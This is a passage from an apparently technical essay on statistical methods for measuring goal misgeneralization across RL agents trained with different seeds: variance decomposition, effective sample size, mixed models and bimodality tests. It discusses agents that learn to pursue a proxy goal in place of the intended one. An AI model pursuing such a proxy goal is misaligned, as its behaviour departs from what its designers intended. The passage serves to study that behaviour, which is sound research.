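No published study appears to have replicated the 100-agent experiment, and larger studies have measured other things. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) describes 3,000 CoinRun agents used as data for a program that predicts how well an agent generalizes, meaning how well it performs in unfamiliar levels. That performance doesn't indicate which goal the agent has learned.

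The 298 maze agents that Brown and Young trained are more relevant to the question because their tests measured preferences between objects. They found that shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour, whereas Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed most of the misgeneralization in their maze to colour. The two studies used different networks, pictures and objects, so their findings don't contradict each other. Preferences also depend heavily on the particular objects. Brown and Young fitted a model to all their agents' choices to estimate how strongly each feature drives generalization. Crosses had a strength of 8.9, plus signs and rings 6.1 each, and diamonds 3.5. Blue had 4.8, red 4.5 and black, which was also the colour of the walls, only 1.6. Red and blue were thus stronger than diamonds but weaker than the other three target shapes.

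With only one seed per recipe, the study can't measure the variance between agents that share a recipe. It does give a rough upper limit on the seed's effect, because the model predicts an agent's choices from its recipe alone, using 57 fitted numbers shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly. The error averaged 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a prediction that gives every outcome the same probability. Fitting a separate set of object scores to each agent's own choices reduced the error to 0.092. The gap between 0.151 and 0.092 should include any effect of the seed on an agent's object scores, along with any mistakes the model makes about the recipe's effects.

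Brown and Young argue that symmetries among their many combinations of colours and shapes serve a similar purpose to extra seeds. If red and blue are interchangeable, an agent trained to reach a red cross and one trained to reach a blue cross are almost like two runs of the same recipe. Training agents on a few of these recipes with many seeds each would measure the seed's effect directly and show how well the symmetries substitute for extra seeds.

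## Differences between agents and chance within each agent

Agents trained with the same recipe but different random seeds will get different test scores even if they behave alike. Each score comes from a limited number of episodes, so some of the spread is luck, and some may come from the levels each agent happened to play. To show that the seed changes an agent's goal, a researcher has to estimate how much of the spread would remain without these two causes.

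Consider three invented recipes. In each of them, the agents go for the proxy in 50% of distinguishing test episodes overall:

- Under the split recipe, half of the agents go for the proxy 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, whatever the level.
- Under the coin-flip recipe, every agent chooses at random in every episode.
- Under the level-driven recipe, every agent follows the same rule, such as going for the proxy whenever it is the nearer object, which happens in half of the levels.

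Suppose a tester takes 100 agents from each recipe, gives each agent 10 episodes on new random levels and pools the results. Each recipe produces about 500 proxy choices in 1,000 episodes, so the tester can't tell the three recipes apart by their pooled percentages.

Agents' individual scores only partly distinguish the recipes. Scores under the split recipe would cluster around 0.2 and 0.8. Under the coin-flip recipe, about a third of the agents would by chance score 0.3 or lower, or 0.7 or higher, and would look as if they had preferences. The level-driven recipe would give the same pattern of scores as the coin-flip recipe, because drawing a random level has the same effect as flipping a coin. Running more episodes on new levels would not distinguish these two.

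### The variance decomposition

Take one agent with true preference score θ_i. If it plays m episodes on randomly drawn levels, its observed score x_i/m varies around θ_i with variance θ_i(1 − θ_i)/m, as for a biased coin. The agents' true scores also vary around μ, with variance σ². The law of total variance adds the variance of the true scores to the average variance around them:

Var(x_i/m) = σ² + E[θ_i(1 − θ_i)]/m.

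The variance of θ_i is E[θ_i²] − μ², so E[θ_i²] = σ² + μ². The average in the last term is therefore μ − μ² − σ², which gives

Var(x_i/m) = σ² + (μ(1 − μ) − σ²)/m.

The first term doesn't depend on m. The second is sampling noise, which shrinks as m grows. With one episode per agent (m = 1), σ² cancels out and leaves μ(1 − μ), so detecting whether agents differ requires at least some of them to play more than one episode, no matter how many are tested.

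The total μ(1 − μ) is the variance of a single outcome, counted as 1 for the proxy and 0 otherwise. The intraclass correlation is the share of this total that is due to which agent is acting:

ρ = σ²/(μ(1 − μ)).

ρ also equals the correlation between two episodes played by the same agent on separately drawn levels. If ρ = 0, one episode doesn't help predict what the same agent will do in the next. If ρ = 1, each agent goes for the same object in every episode, and one episode is enough to find out which.

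For the split recipe, each true score lies 0.3 away from the mean, so σ² = 0.3² = 0.09 and ρ = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. The coin-flip and level-driven recipes both have σ² = 0 and ρ = 0.

### Why 5,000 episodes can be worth 14

Episodes from the same agent partly repeat each other's information. The mean score of n agents with m episodes each has variance

(1/n) × [σ² + (μ(1 − μ) − σ²)/m].

Fully independent episodes, each from a newly trained agent, would have a variance of μ(1 − μ) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent episodes that would estimate μ equally well:

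n_eff = nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Five agents from the split recipe with 1,000 episodes each give n_eff = 5,000/(1 + 999 × 0.36), or about 14. The standard error of μ is then 13 percentage points. Treating the 5,000 episodes as independent would give 0.7 points, which is 19 times too small.

With five agents, the most even split possible between the two kinds is three against two, which puts the pooled score near 0.44 or 0.56 even though μ is 0.5. In about 31% of such experiments, four of the five agents are of one kind and the pooled score is near 0.32 or 0.68. In about 6%, all five are of the same kind.

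A million episodes per agent would still be worth about 14 independent ones, since n_eff can never exceed n/ρ.

### Estimating the variance between agents

The decomposition suggests an estimate of σ²: calculate the variance of the observed scores and subtract the part that sampling noise should produce. Write p̂_i for agent i's observed score x_i/m and s² for the sample variance of these scores (with n − 1 in the denominator). Then

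σ̂² = s² − the average over agents of p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)/(m − 1).

On average, p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) is slightly smaller than θ_i(1 − θ_i), and dividing by m − 1 rather than m corrects for this.

Suppose six agents play 20 episodes each and go for the proxy 4, 6, 9, 11, 14 and 16 times. Their scores run from 0.2 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.053. Subtracting the noise term of 0.011 gives σ̂² = 0.042 and an estimated ρ of about 0.17. The true scores probably have a standard deviation of about 0.2, but six agents are too few to estimate it precisely. If the scores were normally distributed, a 95% interval for their variance would run from about 0.4 to 6 times the observed value.

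When the agents don't really differ, the estimated variance between them comes out negative about half the time. A true variance can't be negative, so researchers often report a negative estimate as zero. That is reasonable for one recipe, but replacing every negative estimate with zero before averaging over many recipes would make the average too high.

A beta-binomial model gives similar answers and a little more. It assumes that the agents' true scores follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Each agent's count is then binomial given its own score. The parameters translate directly into the quantities above:

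μ = a/(a + b)  and  ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

Software finds the values of a and b that make the observed counts most probable. The fitted model also gives a better estimate for each agent, (x_i + a)/(m + a + b), which moves the raw score towards the mean. This adjustment is useful because the highest score in a group is usually partly due to luck. For the six agents, a and b are each estimated at about 2.5, so the agent with 16 proxy choices out of 20 gets 0.74 instead of 0.80.

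A beta distribution can match the variance of the scores without matching their shape. For the split recipe, μ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.36 give a = b = 0.89. This curve is almost flat, which would make all scores from 0 to 1 about equally common, but the real population has only the scores 0.2 and 0.8. Checking whether the scores form two groups therefore requires a separate test.

A logistic mixed model works with log odds instead. It gives each agent a personal deviation u_i from a common baseline β:

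ln(θ_i/(1 − θ_i)) = β + u_i,

where the u_i come from a normal distribution with variance τ². This variance is on a different scale from σ². For the split recipe, the log odds are +1.39 and −1.39, with a variance of 1.92, compared with 0.09 for the scores themselves. A paper that reports "the variance between agents" from such a model needs to state which it means. The model also has trouble with agents that always go for the same object, because their log odds are infinite. Its main advantage is that researchers can add terms for the level, the distance to each object and anything else they recorded.

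### Testing for excess variation

Before interpreting σ̂², a researcher may want to know whether chance alone could have produced the spread. If all agents had the same true score, the sum over agents of

m(p̂_i − μ̂)²/(μ̂(1 − μ̂)),

where μ̂ is the mean observed score, would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the six agents the sum is 21.2. Chance alone would produce about 5 on average and a value this large less than once in 1,000 experiments.

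This test assumes that each agent plays its own random levels. If all agents play the same levels, a permutation test is safer. The researcher shuffles the outcomes among the agents within each level, recalculates the variance of the agents' scores, and repeats this thousands of times. Shuffling this way preserves any tendency of a level to favour the proxy. If the real variance exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the agents differ.

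A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. With 100 agents and 1,000 episodes each, the chi-squared test would usually detect a standard deviation of just one percentage point between true scores, so the size of σ is more informative than the p-value.

### When every agent plays the same levels

Giving all agents the same levels is fairer, but the binomial formula can then overstate the variance between their scores. Suppose every agent from the level-driven recipe plays the same 20 levels, and the proxy is nearer in 12 of them. Every agent then scores 0.6. The binomial formula predicts a variance of about 0.012 between their scores, but the actual variance is zero.

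Write q_j for the share of agents that go for the proxy in level j, and v for the average of q_j(1 − q_j) over all levels. With m shared levels and one episode on each, the expected variance between the agents' scores is

σ² + (v − σ²)/m.

This is the earlier formula with v in place of μ(1 − μ). A level in which every agent makes the same choice contributes nothing to v, so v is smaller than μ(1 − μ) whenever agents choose the proxy more often in some levels than in others. Subtracting ordinary binomial noise would then remove too much and could hide a real difference between agents.

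Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, proved a formula of this form for the errors of classifiers, with test images in place of levels. It leads to an unbiased estimate of the real variance between runs. In the notation used here,

σ̂² = (m/(m − 1)) × (s² − (1/m²) × the sum of v_j over all test items),

where v_j is the variance, between runs, of the outcome on item j.

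Jordan applied this to an unusually large population of networks. In the main experiment, Jordan trained 60,000 networks for each of four training lengths on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed within each length. After 64 epochs (passes through the training data), the networks classified an average of 94.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and the best network's accuracy was 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst's.

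To see whether the highest-scoring seeds had produced better networks, Jordan divided the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half. Almost all of their advantage on the first half came from the particular images in it.

The formula leads to the same conclusion. If errors on different images were independent, the networks' accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the observed value was 0.149. From this small excess, Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. The binomial formula would not have worked here, because it overestimates the variance by a factor of about 2.5, and subtracting its estimate from the observed variance gives a negative number.

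Other networks gave different results, as the following table shows. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. Jordan trained two sizes of BERT, a pretrained language model, 1,000 times each on a task called MRPC.

| Training | Observed standard deviation (percentage points) | Estimated real standard deviation (percentage points) | Real share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 | about 86% |
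| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 | about 5% |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 | about 8% |
| BERT, smaller version | 0.80 | 0.21 | about 7% |
| BERT, larger version | 2.24 | 2.08 | about 86% |

The observed spread alone does not show how much of the variation is real. Most of the smaller BERT's variation was noise, even though it varied more than the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 4 epochs, whose variation was mostly real. A small change in the observed spread can also accompany a large change in the real spread. When Jordan doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, the observed standard deviation on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated real variance grew about fivefold.

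"Noise" in these results means that the networks disagree about individual images in ways that cancel out over a large test. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer whenever it sees the same image, so the noise doesn't come from randomness within each network. In one of Jordan's examples, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If success on one were unrelated to success on the other, 21.97% should get both right, and 21.83% did. Each network had its own set of errors, but hardly any network was better overall.

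The same could happen with goals. A recipe with σ² near zero might still produce agents that pursue the proxy in quite different levels, since equal scores would only mean that they pursue it equally often.

### Larger differences under distribution shift

The reassuring results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come from tests that resemble the training data. A test that can distinguish between learned goals has to differ from most or all of the training levels, so Jordan's experiments with unfamiliar images are more comparable to it.

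Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and tested them on five sets of images. On the ordinary validation set, the real standard deviation between networks was 0.034 percentage points. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set meant to resemble the original, it was 0.071. It was much larger on three sets designed to differ from the training images: 0.179 for ObjectNet, 0.181 for ImageNet-R and 0.257 for ImageNet-Sketch. The variance on ImageNet-Sketch was about 57 times that on the validation set.

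A network's advantage on one unfamiliar image set mostly did not carry over to another. Accuracy on ImageNet-R explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with less than 1% for every other pair of sets. Jordan attributes the exception to the many sketch-like images in both sets. The maze agents trained on yellow lines likewise differed much more in some tests than in others.

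Jordan says the cause of the extra variance is unknown, but takes the result as evidence for a theory by Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry. In logistic regression, a much simpler model, they found that the initial weights affect a model's behaviour more when the inputs are unlike anything in its training data. A weight that never affects the output on a training example isn't changed by training, so it keeps its random starting value. This is close to what happens when a maze agent's training levels never separate two goals.

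The comparison is limited because Jordan measured accuracy, which is weak evidence of which features a network relies on, and because 0.257 percentage points is far smaller than the 30 points in the invented split recipe. Even so, the comparison illustrates that stable results on familiar tests don't guarantee stable results elsewhere.

### Separating chance from context

The coin-flip and level-driven recipes are still easy to confuse if every agent plays each level only once. To separate them, a tester has every agent play the same set of levels, repeating each level several times. The layout, starting positions and objects stay the same across repeats. The only change is in the random numbers that affect actions and events during the episode.

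Write p_ij for the probability that agent i goes for the proxy in level j. It breaks down into four parts:

p_ij = μ + A_i + L_j + I_ij.

A_i is the agent effect, θ_i − μ, so its variance is σ². L_j is the level effect, the extent to which level j attracts all agents to the proxy more than the average level does. I_ij is the agent-by-level effect, which covers whatever is peculiar to this agent in this level. Chance within the episode comes on top, with an average variance of E[p_ij(1 − p_ij)]. The four variances add up to μ(1 − μ), which is 0.25 for all of these recipes:

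| Recipe | Agent | Level | Agent by level | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Coin-flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Level-driven | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Personal rules | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The last row is a fourth invented recipe. Half of its agents choose the proxy only when it is to the left of the other object, and the other half only when it is to the right. Every agent scores 0.5, and in every level half of the agents choose the proxy. If each agent played each level once, the individual scores and the totals for each level would look just like those of coin-flipping agents. If the agents played a level again, those with a fixed rule would make the same choice, whereas coin-flipping agents would change their choice half the time.

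A researcher can estimate all four variances by counting how often pairs of episodes disagree, meaning that an agent goes for the proxy in one but not in the other. Half the disagreement rate equals the total variance minus whatever the two episodes have in common. Suppose the rates are as follows:

- same agent, same level: 12%, so chance contributes 0.06;
- same agent, different levels: 34%, half of which is 0.17;
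- different agents, same level: 40%, half of which is 0.20;
- different agents, different levels: 50%, so the total is 0.25.

The agent variance is then 0.25 − 0.17 = 0.08, and the level variance is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. Subtracting these and the 0.06 for chance from the total of 0.25 leaves 0.06 for the agent-by-level effect. A logistic mixed model with terms for agent, level and their combination separates the same effects on the log-odds scale and handles missing episodes better.

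With one episode per level, as in the tests by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, a researcher can estimate agent and level effects but cannot separate the agent-by-level effect from chance. The object scores that Brown and Young fitted to their agents' choices are similarly ambiguous. A predicted probability of 0.67 could mean that an agent chooses the object two thirds of the time in every maze, or every time in two thirds of the mazes. The second possibility is plausible because an agent earned 1 in training for reaching its target and lost 0.1 for every other step. This reward favours short routes, so an agent with two equally attractive objects in view may take the nearer one.

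If an agent's choice depends on the level, the overall percentage also depends on which levels the tester included. Agents that always take the nearer object will choose the proxy 50% of the time if it is nearer in half of the levels, and 80% of the time if it is nearer in 80% of them.

### Greedy and sampled actions

The way the tester chooses actions from the policy partly determines how much chance remains in an episode. The tester can sample from the policy's action probabilities, as PPO does during training, or always take the most probable action (acting greedily).

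In a maze without random events, a greedy agent does the same thing each time it plays a level. One episode per level is therefore enough, and any variation in the agent's choices must come from differences between levels. This makes greedy play useful for finding which levels lead an agent to the proxy.

However, greedy play exaggerates weak preferences, which can make small, continuous variation look like two opposite kinds of agent. In a level with a single fork, one agent might turn towards the proxy with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.45. Their scores would be 0.55 and 0.45 with sampled actions, but 1 and 0 with greedy actions. If half of the population resembled each agent, σ² would be 0.0025 with sampled actions and 0.25 with greedy actions, a hundredfold difference for the same networks.

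Sampling actions shows how strong a preference is, but it needs repeated episodes, because a single episode can't show whether the agent would do the same again. Sampling also helps avoid an artefact of greedy play. If a greedy agent without memory returns to a cell and nothing else in the maze has changed, it repeats the same actions and loops until time runs out. A random action can break the loop, so a greedy agent may fail a capability check that the same network passes with sampled actions.

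Testing each agent both ways on the same levels takes little compute compared with training it. For deployment decisions, the more relevant score comes from testing the agent the way it will act in use.

### Agents that pursue mixtures of goals

Context dependence also appears in agents trained for experiments on goal misgeneralization. Dorn and colleagues studied agents that pursued mixtures of goals in a simple environment. They could specify some goals through explicit conditioning, which gives the agent the goal as an input, but not others. The agents' choice of goal was often inexplicable. The researchers propose that subtle features of the environment select the goal, much as an explicit instruction would, and call this implicit goal conditioning. They tried to work out which features have this effect.

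A mixture alone is compatible with every row of the table of invented recipes, but under implicit goal conditioning an agent should usually make the same choice when it replays a level. The variance should then appear as a level effect or an agent-by-level effect. A large level effect would mean that agents from different seeds respond to the same features, probably because of something in the recipe. A large agent-by-level effect would mean that each run has learned its own response to the environment. If an agent's choices change freely between repeats of the same level, looking for a hidden feature is probably a waste of time.

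When an agent's choices are repeatable, a tester can look for the feature behind them by changing one thing at a time, for example by swapping the two objects, moving the agent's starting position or replacing the background. If the agent goes for the other object after the swap, it was probably heading for a place rather than a particular object. A regression on recorded features, such as the distance to each object, can cover many levels at once, but it can't test features that nobody recorded.

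Sometimes the designer wants the choice to depend on context. In a gridworld by Shah and colleagues, agents earn reward for apples and can collect shields against monsters. In one version, training episodes last only 25 steps and monsters are almost always present, so an agent could learn to prefer shields only when monsters are around, as intended, or to prefer them always. In longer test episodes, the agents often destroy all the monsters, and the two goals lead to different behaviour only after that. An average over the whole episode would mix the two situations, so the tester has to score the steps after the last monster is destroyed separately.

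## Two kinds of agent or a continuum

The variance σ² measures how much agents' preference scores differ, but not how they are distributed. The split recipe, with half of its agents at 0.2 and half at 0.8, has the same mean and variance as a beta distribution that spreads the scores almost evenly from 0 to 1.

An adoption rate means different things in the two populations. The split recipe produces a bimodal population, with scores in two separate peaks, so 50% of agents count as having the proxy goal at any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8. The beta distribution produces a graded population, with scores spread continuously rather than in separate groups, so the adoption rate depends on the threshold as much as on the agents. At a threshold of 0.3, 69% of agents count as having the goal, but at 0.7 only 31% do.

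The difference also affects how easily a tester can sort agents. Ten episodes are enough to put an agent from the split recipe in the right group about 97% of the time. In a graded population, many agents lie close to any threshold, and running more episodes only measures more precisely how close they are.

### Plotting every agent

The simplest method is to plot one dot per agent, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did. Histograms and smoothed curves are easier to read, but their peaks depend on the bin width or the amount of smoothing. *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal, 2016) illustrates this with the thickness of 485 Mexican stamps from 1872. The curve has four peaks with one amount of smoothing and seven with roughly half as much.

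A plot can also hide real groups when each agent plays too few episodes. Suppose half of the agents have a true score of 0.35 and half 0.65. With 10 episodes each, the observed scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.15 due to chance, so the groups are only 2 standard deviations apart. At that distance, two normal distributions of equal size and width merge into a single peak, according to conditions that *Performance of Modality Tests on the Existence of Bimodality* (Shah, Akbar and Nawaz) takes from Robertson and Fryer. With 100 episodes per agent, the groups would be more than 6 standard deviations apart and easy to see.

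### The dip test

Hartigan's dip test checks whether a sample has more than one peak. It starts from the cumulative curve, which gives the share of agents at or below each score. If the population has one peak, this curve gets steadily steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip measures how far the observed curve lies from the closest curve with that shape. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, write it as

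Dip = the minimum, over all one-peaked curves G, of the largest vertical distance between the observed curve and G.

A larger dip means a stronger departure from a single peak. With n agents, the dip can't fall below 1/(2n), and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half of the agents score 0 and half score 1 (Mächler, *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*).

To get a p-value, software draws many samples of n scores from a uniform distribution and finds the fraction whose dip is at least as large as the observed one. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, chose the uniform distribution because, in large samples, it is the one-peaked distribution hardest to tell from a multi-peaked one. A bell-shaped population usually produces smaller dips than a uniform one, so the test rarely mistakes it for two groups, but it also often misses two groups that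 do exist. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues describe this way of calculating p-values as extremely conservative.

A less conservative version of the dip test draws its comparison samples from a smooth one-peaked curve fitted to the data. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a study of animal ornaments, uses a test of this kind. In small samples with two real groups, the test gave lower p-values than the standard dip test.

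The dip test also assumes that scores can take any value. With 10 episodes per agent, only 11 scores are possible, which can cause a false alarm. Suppose 100 agents all choose at random, so that every true score is 0.5. About 20 of them will score 0.4, 25 will score 0.5 and 20 will score 0.6. The cumulative curve then jumps by about 0.2 at 0.4 and again at 0.6. A one-peaked curve can jump only at its peak, so the dip must be at least half of the second-largest jump, or about 0.1. For 100 agents, that is far larger than the uniform distribution normally produces, so the test would report several peaks even though the agents do not differ. Using comparison samples with the same number of episodes per agent avoids this problem. The problem is also small with 1,000 episodes per agent.

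Di Martino and colleagues warn that in very large samples, the test flags irregularities too small to matter. This is unlikely to be a problem here, because each data point requires training a neural network, which limits the sample size.

### The bimodality coefficient

The bimodality coefficient needs only the sample size and two measures of shape. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are. The formula, as Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, give it, is

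BC = (skewness² + 1) / (excess kurtosis + 3(n − 1)²/((n − 2)(n − 3))),

where excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution. A large uniform sample gives 5/9, or about 0.555, and researchers take higher values as a sign of two peaks.

Skewness raises the coefficient whether or not there is a second peak. Pfister and colleagues showed this with constructed samples of 100 values. A sample with one peak and a long tail had a higher coefficient than one with two obvious peaks. Preference scores can easily have this shape. Suppose most agents rarely go for the proxy and higher scores become steadily rarer, following a beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 3. The distribution has one peak, at 0, but its coefficient is 0.562, above the benchmark.

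The benchmark is misleading in small samples. If five agents always go for the proxy and five never do, the two groups are perfectly separated, but the formula gives only 0.566. There is also no standard significance test because, according to Pfister and colleagues, nobody can derive the coefficient's probability distribution. A researcher can still simulate that distribution for a particular one-peaked population.

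*Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process* (Freeman and Dale, 2012) compared these methods on 17,600 simulated samples of 250 to 2,000 values, many of them skewed. In samples from a single group, the dip test never indicated two peaks. The bimodality coefficient did so in 21% of cases according to the paper's text and 14% according to its summary table. A third method used Akaike's information criterion, a score that improves with fit and worsens with each additional parameter, to choose between one normal distribution and a mixture of two. It wrongly chose the mixture in 81% of cases, partly because a second normal distribution can improve the fit to a long tail.

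The dip test detected roughly 60% of the samples with two groups. That figure understates the test's ability to find peaks, because Freeman and Dale counted every mixture as bimodal, even when the groups were only one standard deviation apart and formed a single peak before any skew was added.

### Mixtures of binomials

A mixture model describes the groups directly. If a share w of the agents go for the proxy with probability p₁ and the rest with probability p₂, the number of proxy choices x in m episodes has the distribution

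P(x) = w × Binomial(x; m, p₁) + (1 − w) × Binomial(x; m, p₂).

Software finds the w, p₁ and p₂ that make the observed counts most probable. This uses the counts directly, so the limited number of possible scores is not a problem.

The choice of comparison model matters more than the fitting. A single binomial assumes that all agents have the same true score, so a mixture of two binomials will fit better whenever agents differ, even if their scores vary continuously. A single beta-binomial is a better comparison because it allows a continuous spread. The fitted curve still needs checking, because a beta distribution also has two peaks, at 0 and 1, when its parameters a and b are both below 1.

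A mixture of two binomials also assumes that all agents within a group have the same true score. With 1,000 episodes per agent, the standard error of a score is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so a group whose true scores vary by 5 points won't fit a single binomial. Adding a third or fourth component will then improve the fit, even if the extra components don't correspond to separate goals. Replacing each binomial with a beta-binomial allows spread within the groups but raises the number of parameters from three to five, which is too many to estimate with any confidence from ten agents.

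The model with more parameters always fits at least as well, so the comparison has to allow for that. The usual chi-squared approximation doesn't hold for mixtures, because w has no effect when the two groups are the same. Researchers can use a parametric bootstrap instead. They fit the single beta-binomial, generate thousands of artificial populations from it with the same numbers of agents and episodes, and fit both models to each. If adding a second group improves the fit more in the real data than in 95% of the artificial populations, a single beta-binomial is an unlikely explanation.

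Alternatively, the researcher can fit both models to some of the agents and compare how well they predict the counts of the others. Whole agents must be held out because the aim is to predict what a new run will produce. With 10 agents, one unusual agent can determine the result. Both methods also rely on the binomial's assumptions, so shared levels that push all agents towards the same choice will distort their results.

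### One episode reveals only the mean

If each agent plays too few episodes, the groups cannot be identified, however many agents there are. A mixture of K binomials is identifiable if and only if each agent plays at least 2K − 1 episodes. Identifiable means that only one set of parameter values fits the distribution of counts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) credits this result to Blischke and Teicher, who proved it in the 1960s. Two groups therefore require at least three episodes per agent, and three groups require at least five.

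A mixture of K kinds of agent has 2K − 1 unknowns, made up of K values of p and K − 1 independent shares. With m episodes per agent there are m + 1 possible counts, and their probabilities add up to 1, so the data provide m independent numbers. Identifying the mixture therefore takes at least 2K − 1 episodes per agent. One episode per agent gives only the mean of p, μ. Two also give the variance, but not the shape of the distribution.

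The split recipe illustrates this. Compare it with an invented lopsided recipe, in which about 74% of agents have a true score of 0.32 and 26% have a true score of 1. Both recipes have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09. The percentages below are the shares of agents with each number of proxy choices:

| Recipe and episodes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, two episodes | 34% | 32% | 34% | – |
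| Lopsided, two episodes | 34% | 32% | 34% | – |
| Split, three episodes | 26% | 24% | 24% | 26% |
| Lopsided, three episodes | 23% | 33% | 15% | 29% |

With two episodes per agent, even a million agents would not show whether half or a quarter of the population has a score above 0.5. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) shows the same problem in simulated data, where estimates from two trials spread over a set of equally good answers. Three episodes per agent can distinguish the two cases in principle, but distinguishing them reliably would still take roughly a hundred agents. The 2K − 1 rule therefore gives only the minimum number of episodes, and a sensible experiment would use far more.

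### Two peaks among 10, 30 or 100 agents

Most published simulations use larger samples than anyone is likely to have of trained agents. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* reports that, with 31,000 values split equally between two normally distributed groups, the dip test became significant once the groups were about 2.4 standard deviations apart. In Freeman and Dale's simulated samples of 2,000 without skew, the groups had to be about 3 standard deviations apart when they were equal in size, 4 when the smaller group made up 25% of the sample, 5 at 10% and 7 at 5%.

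A formula from cancer research summarizes these figures quite well. *The Bimodality Index* combines the distance δ between two groups, in standard deviations, with the share π of one of them:

BI = δ × √(π(1 − π)).

The four thresholds give values between 1.5 and 1.7. A group of 10% therefore has to lie much further from the rest than a group of 50% to be equally visible. The paper also derives a sample size from the index, but its calculation is for comparing the means of two known groups, and finding out whether the groups exist takes more data.

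Tests on small samples do much worse when groups overlap. Shah, Akbar and Nawaz simulated a broad group with a narrow one overlapping one side of it, and tried four tests on samples of 60. The tests found the second peak in only 2.4% to 11.6% of samples, which is little better than their 5% false alarm rate.

We can roughly estimate what the dip test could detect with 10, 30 or 100 agents in the ideal case, where all agents in a group get exactly the same score. If k of n agents belong to the smaller group, the dip is k/(2n). In one of Mächler's examples, 63 observations with a dip of 0.0595 have a p-value of 0.087, so a group of 7 among 63, with a dip of 0.0556, would have a higher p-value. The dip expected by chance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, which gives an approximate minimum size for the smaller group at other sample sizes. The last three columns show how often a sample would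 contain enough agents of each kind, for three true adoption rates.

| Agents trained | Smallest detectable group | Adoption rate 50% | Adoption rate 20% | Adoption rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 89% | 32% | 7% |
| 30 | 6 | over 99% | 57% | 7% |
| 100 | 10 | over 99% | over 99% | 55% |

These percentages are optimistic, because agents within a real group vary somewhat and the usual 5% significance level is slightly stricter than 0.087. A dip test with ten agents can detect a clean, even split, but almost nothing subtler. A non-significant result with 10 or 30 agents is therefore weak evidence for a continuum.

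Other tests may be better at finding small groups. *Power to detect normal mixtures* compared twenty tests and found that the best choice depended on how unequal the groups were in size. When one group made up more than 85% of the sample, a simple test for skewness was among the best. But a graded population with a long tail is also skewed, so skewness alone can't distinguish a small separate group from a long tail.

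### Peaks that depend on the scale

Even two real peaks do not show that the agents fall into two kinds. Suppose that each agent has some underlying inclination towards the proxy, measured in log odds:

u = ln(θ/(1 − θ)).

Let u follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², as in a logistic mixed model with β = 0. This distribution has one peak, at 0. The distribution of θ can still have two peaks, because converting u to θ squeezes wide ranges of u into narrow ranges of θ near 0 and 1.

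To see when this happens, write the density of θ. A change in u of size du corresponds to a change in θ of size θ(1 − θ)du, so the density of θ is the normal density of u divided by θ(1 − θ). Its logarithm is

ln f(θ) = −u²/(2τ²) − ln θ − ln(1 − θ) + constant.

Its slope with respect to u is −u/τ² + 2θ − 1. Since 2θ − 1 equals tanh(u/2), the density has a peak or a low point wherever

tanh(u/2) = u/τ².

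One solution is always u = 0, which means θ = 0.5. The left side has a slope of 1/2 at zero and flattens out in both directions, while the right side is a straight line with slope 1/τ². They meet again, once on each side of zero, only if the line is less steep than the curve at zero, so that 1/τ² < 1/2. The scores therefore have two peaks exactly when τ² > 2, with a low point at 0.5 between them.

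With τ² = 4, for example, the scores peak at about 0.02 and 0.98. The underlying inclination has a single peak, but anyone who saw these scores might conclude that training produces two kinds of agent. The adoption rate still depends on the threshold, falling from 66% at 0.3 to 34% at 0.7, because a third of the agents score between those values.

This could easily happen in practice. The formula that Brown and Young fitted to their agents' choices turns the difference between two object scores into a probability in this way, so differences that vary smoothly between agents could produce two peaks in their choices. Greedy play makes this more likely.

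A gap in the distribution is better evidence of separate groups than two peaks are. If no agent has a θ between 0.3 and 0.7, then no agent has a u between −0.85 and 0.85, and any other measure that preserves the order of the agents also has a gap. The adoption rate is also the same for every threshold in the gap. With few agents, though, a gap may be due to chance.

The right scale depends on the claim. Someone choosing an agent to use cares how often it goes for the proxy, so θ is the relevant scale, and an agent with θ = 0.98 is a problem however u is distributed. The claim that training settles on one of two distinct solutions needs support from other measurements. For instance, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found two groups of language models in both accuracy and a continuous measure of error.

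### False peaks and hidden ones

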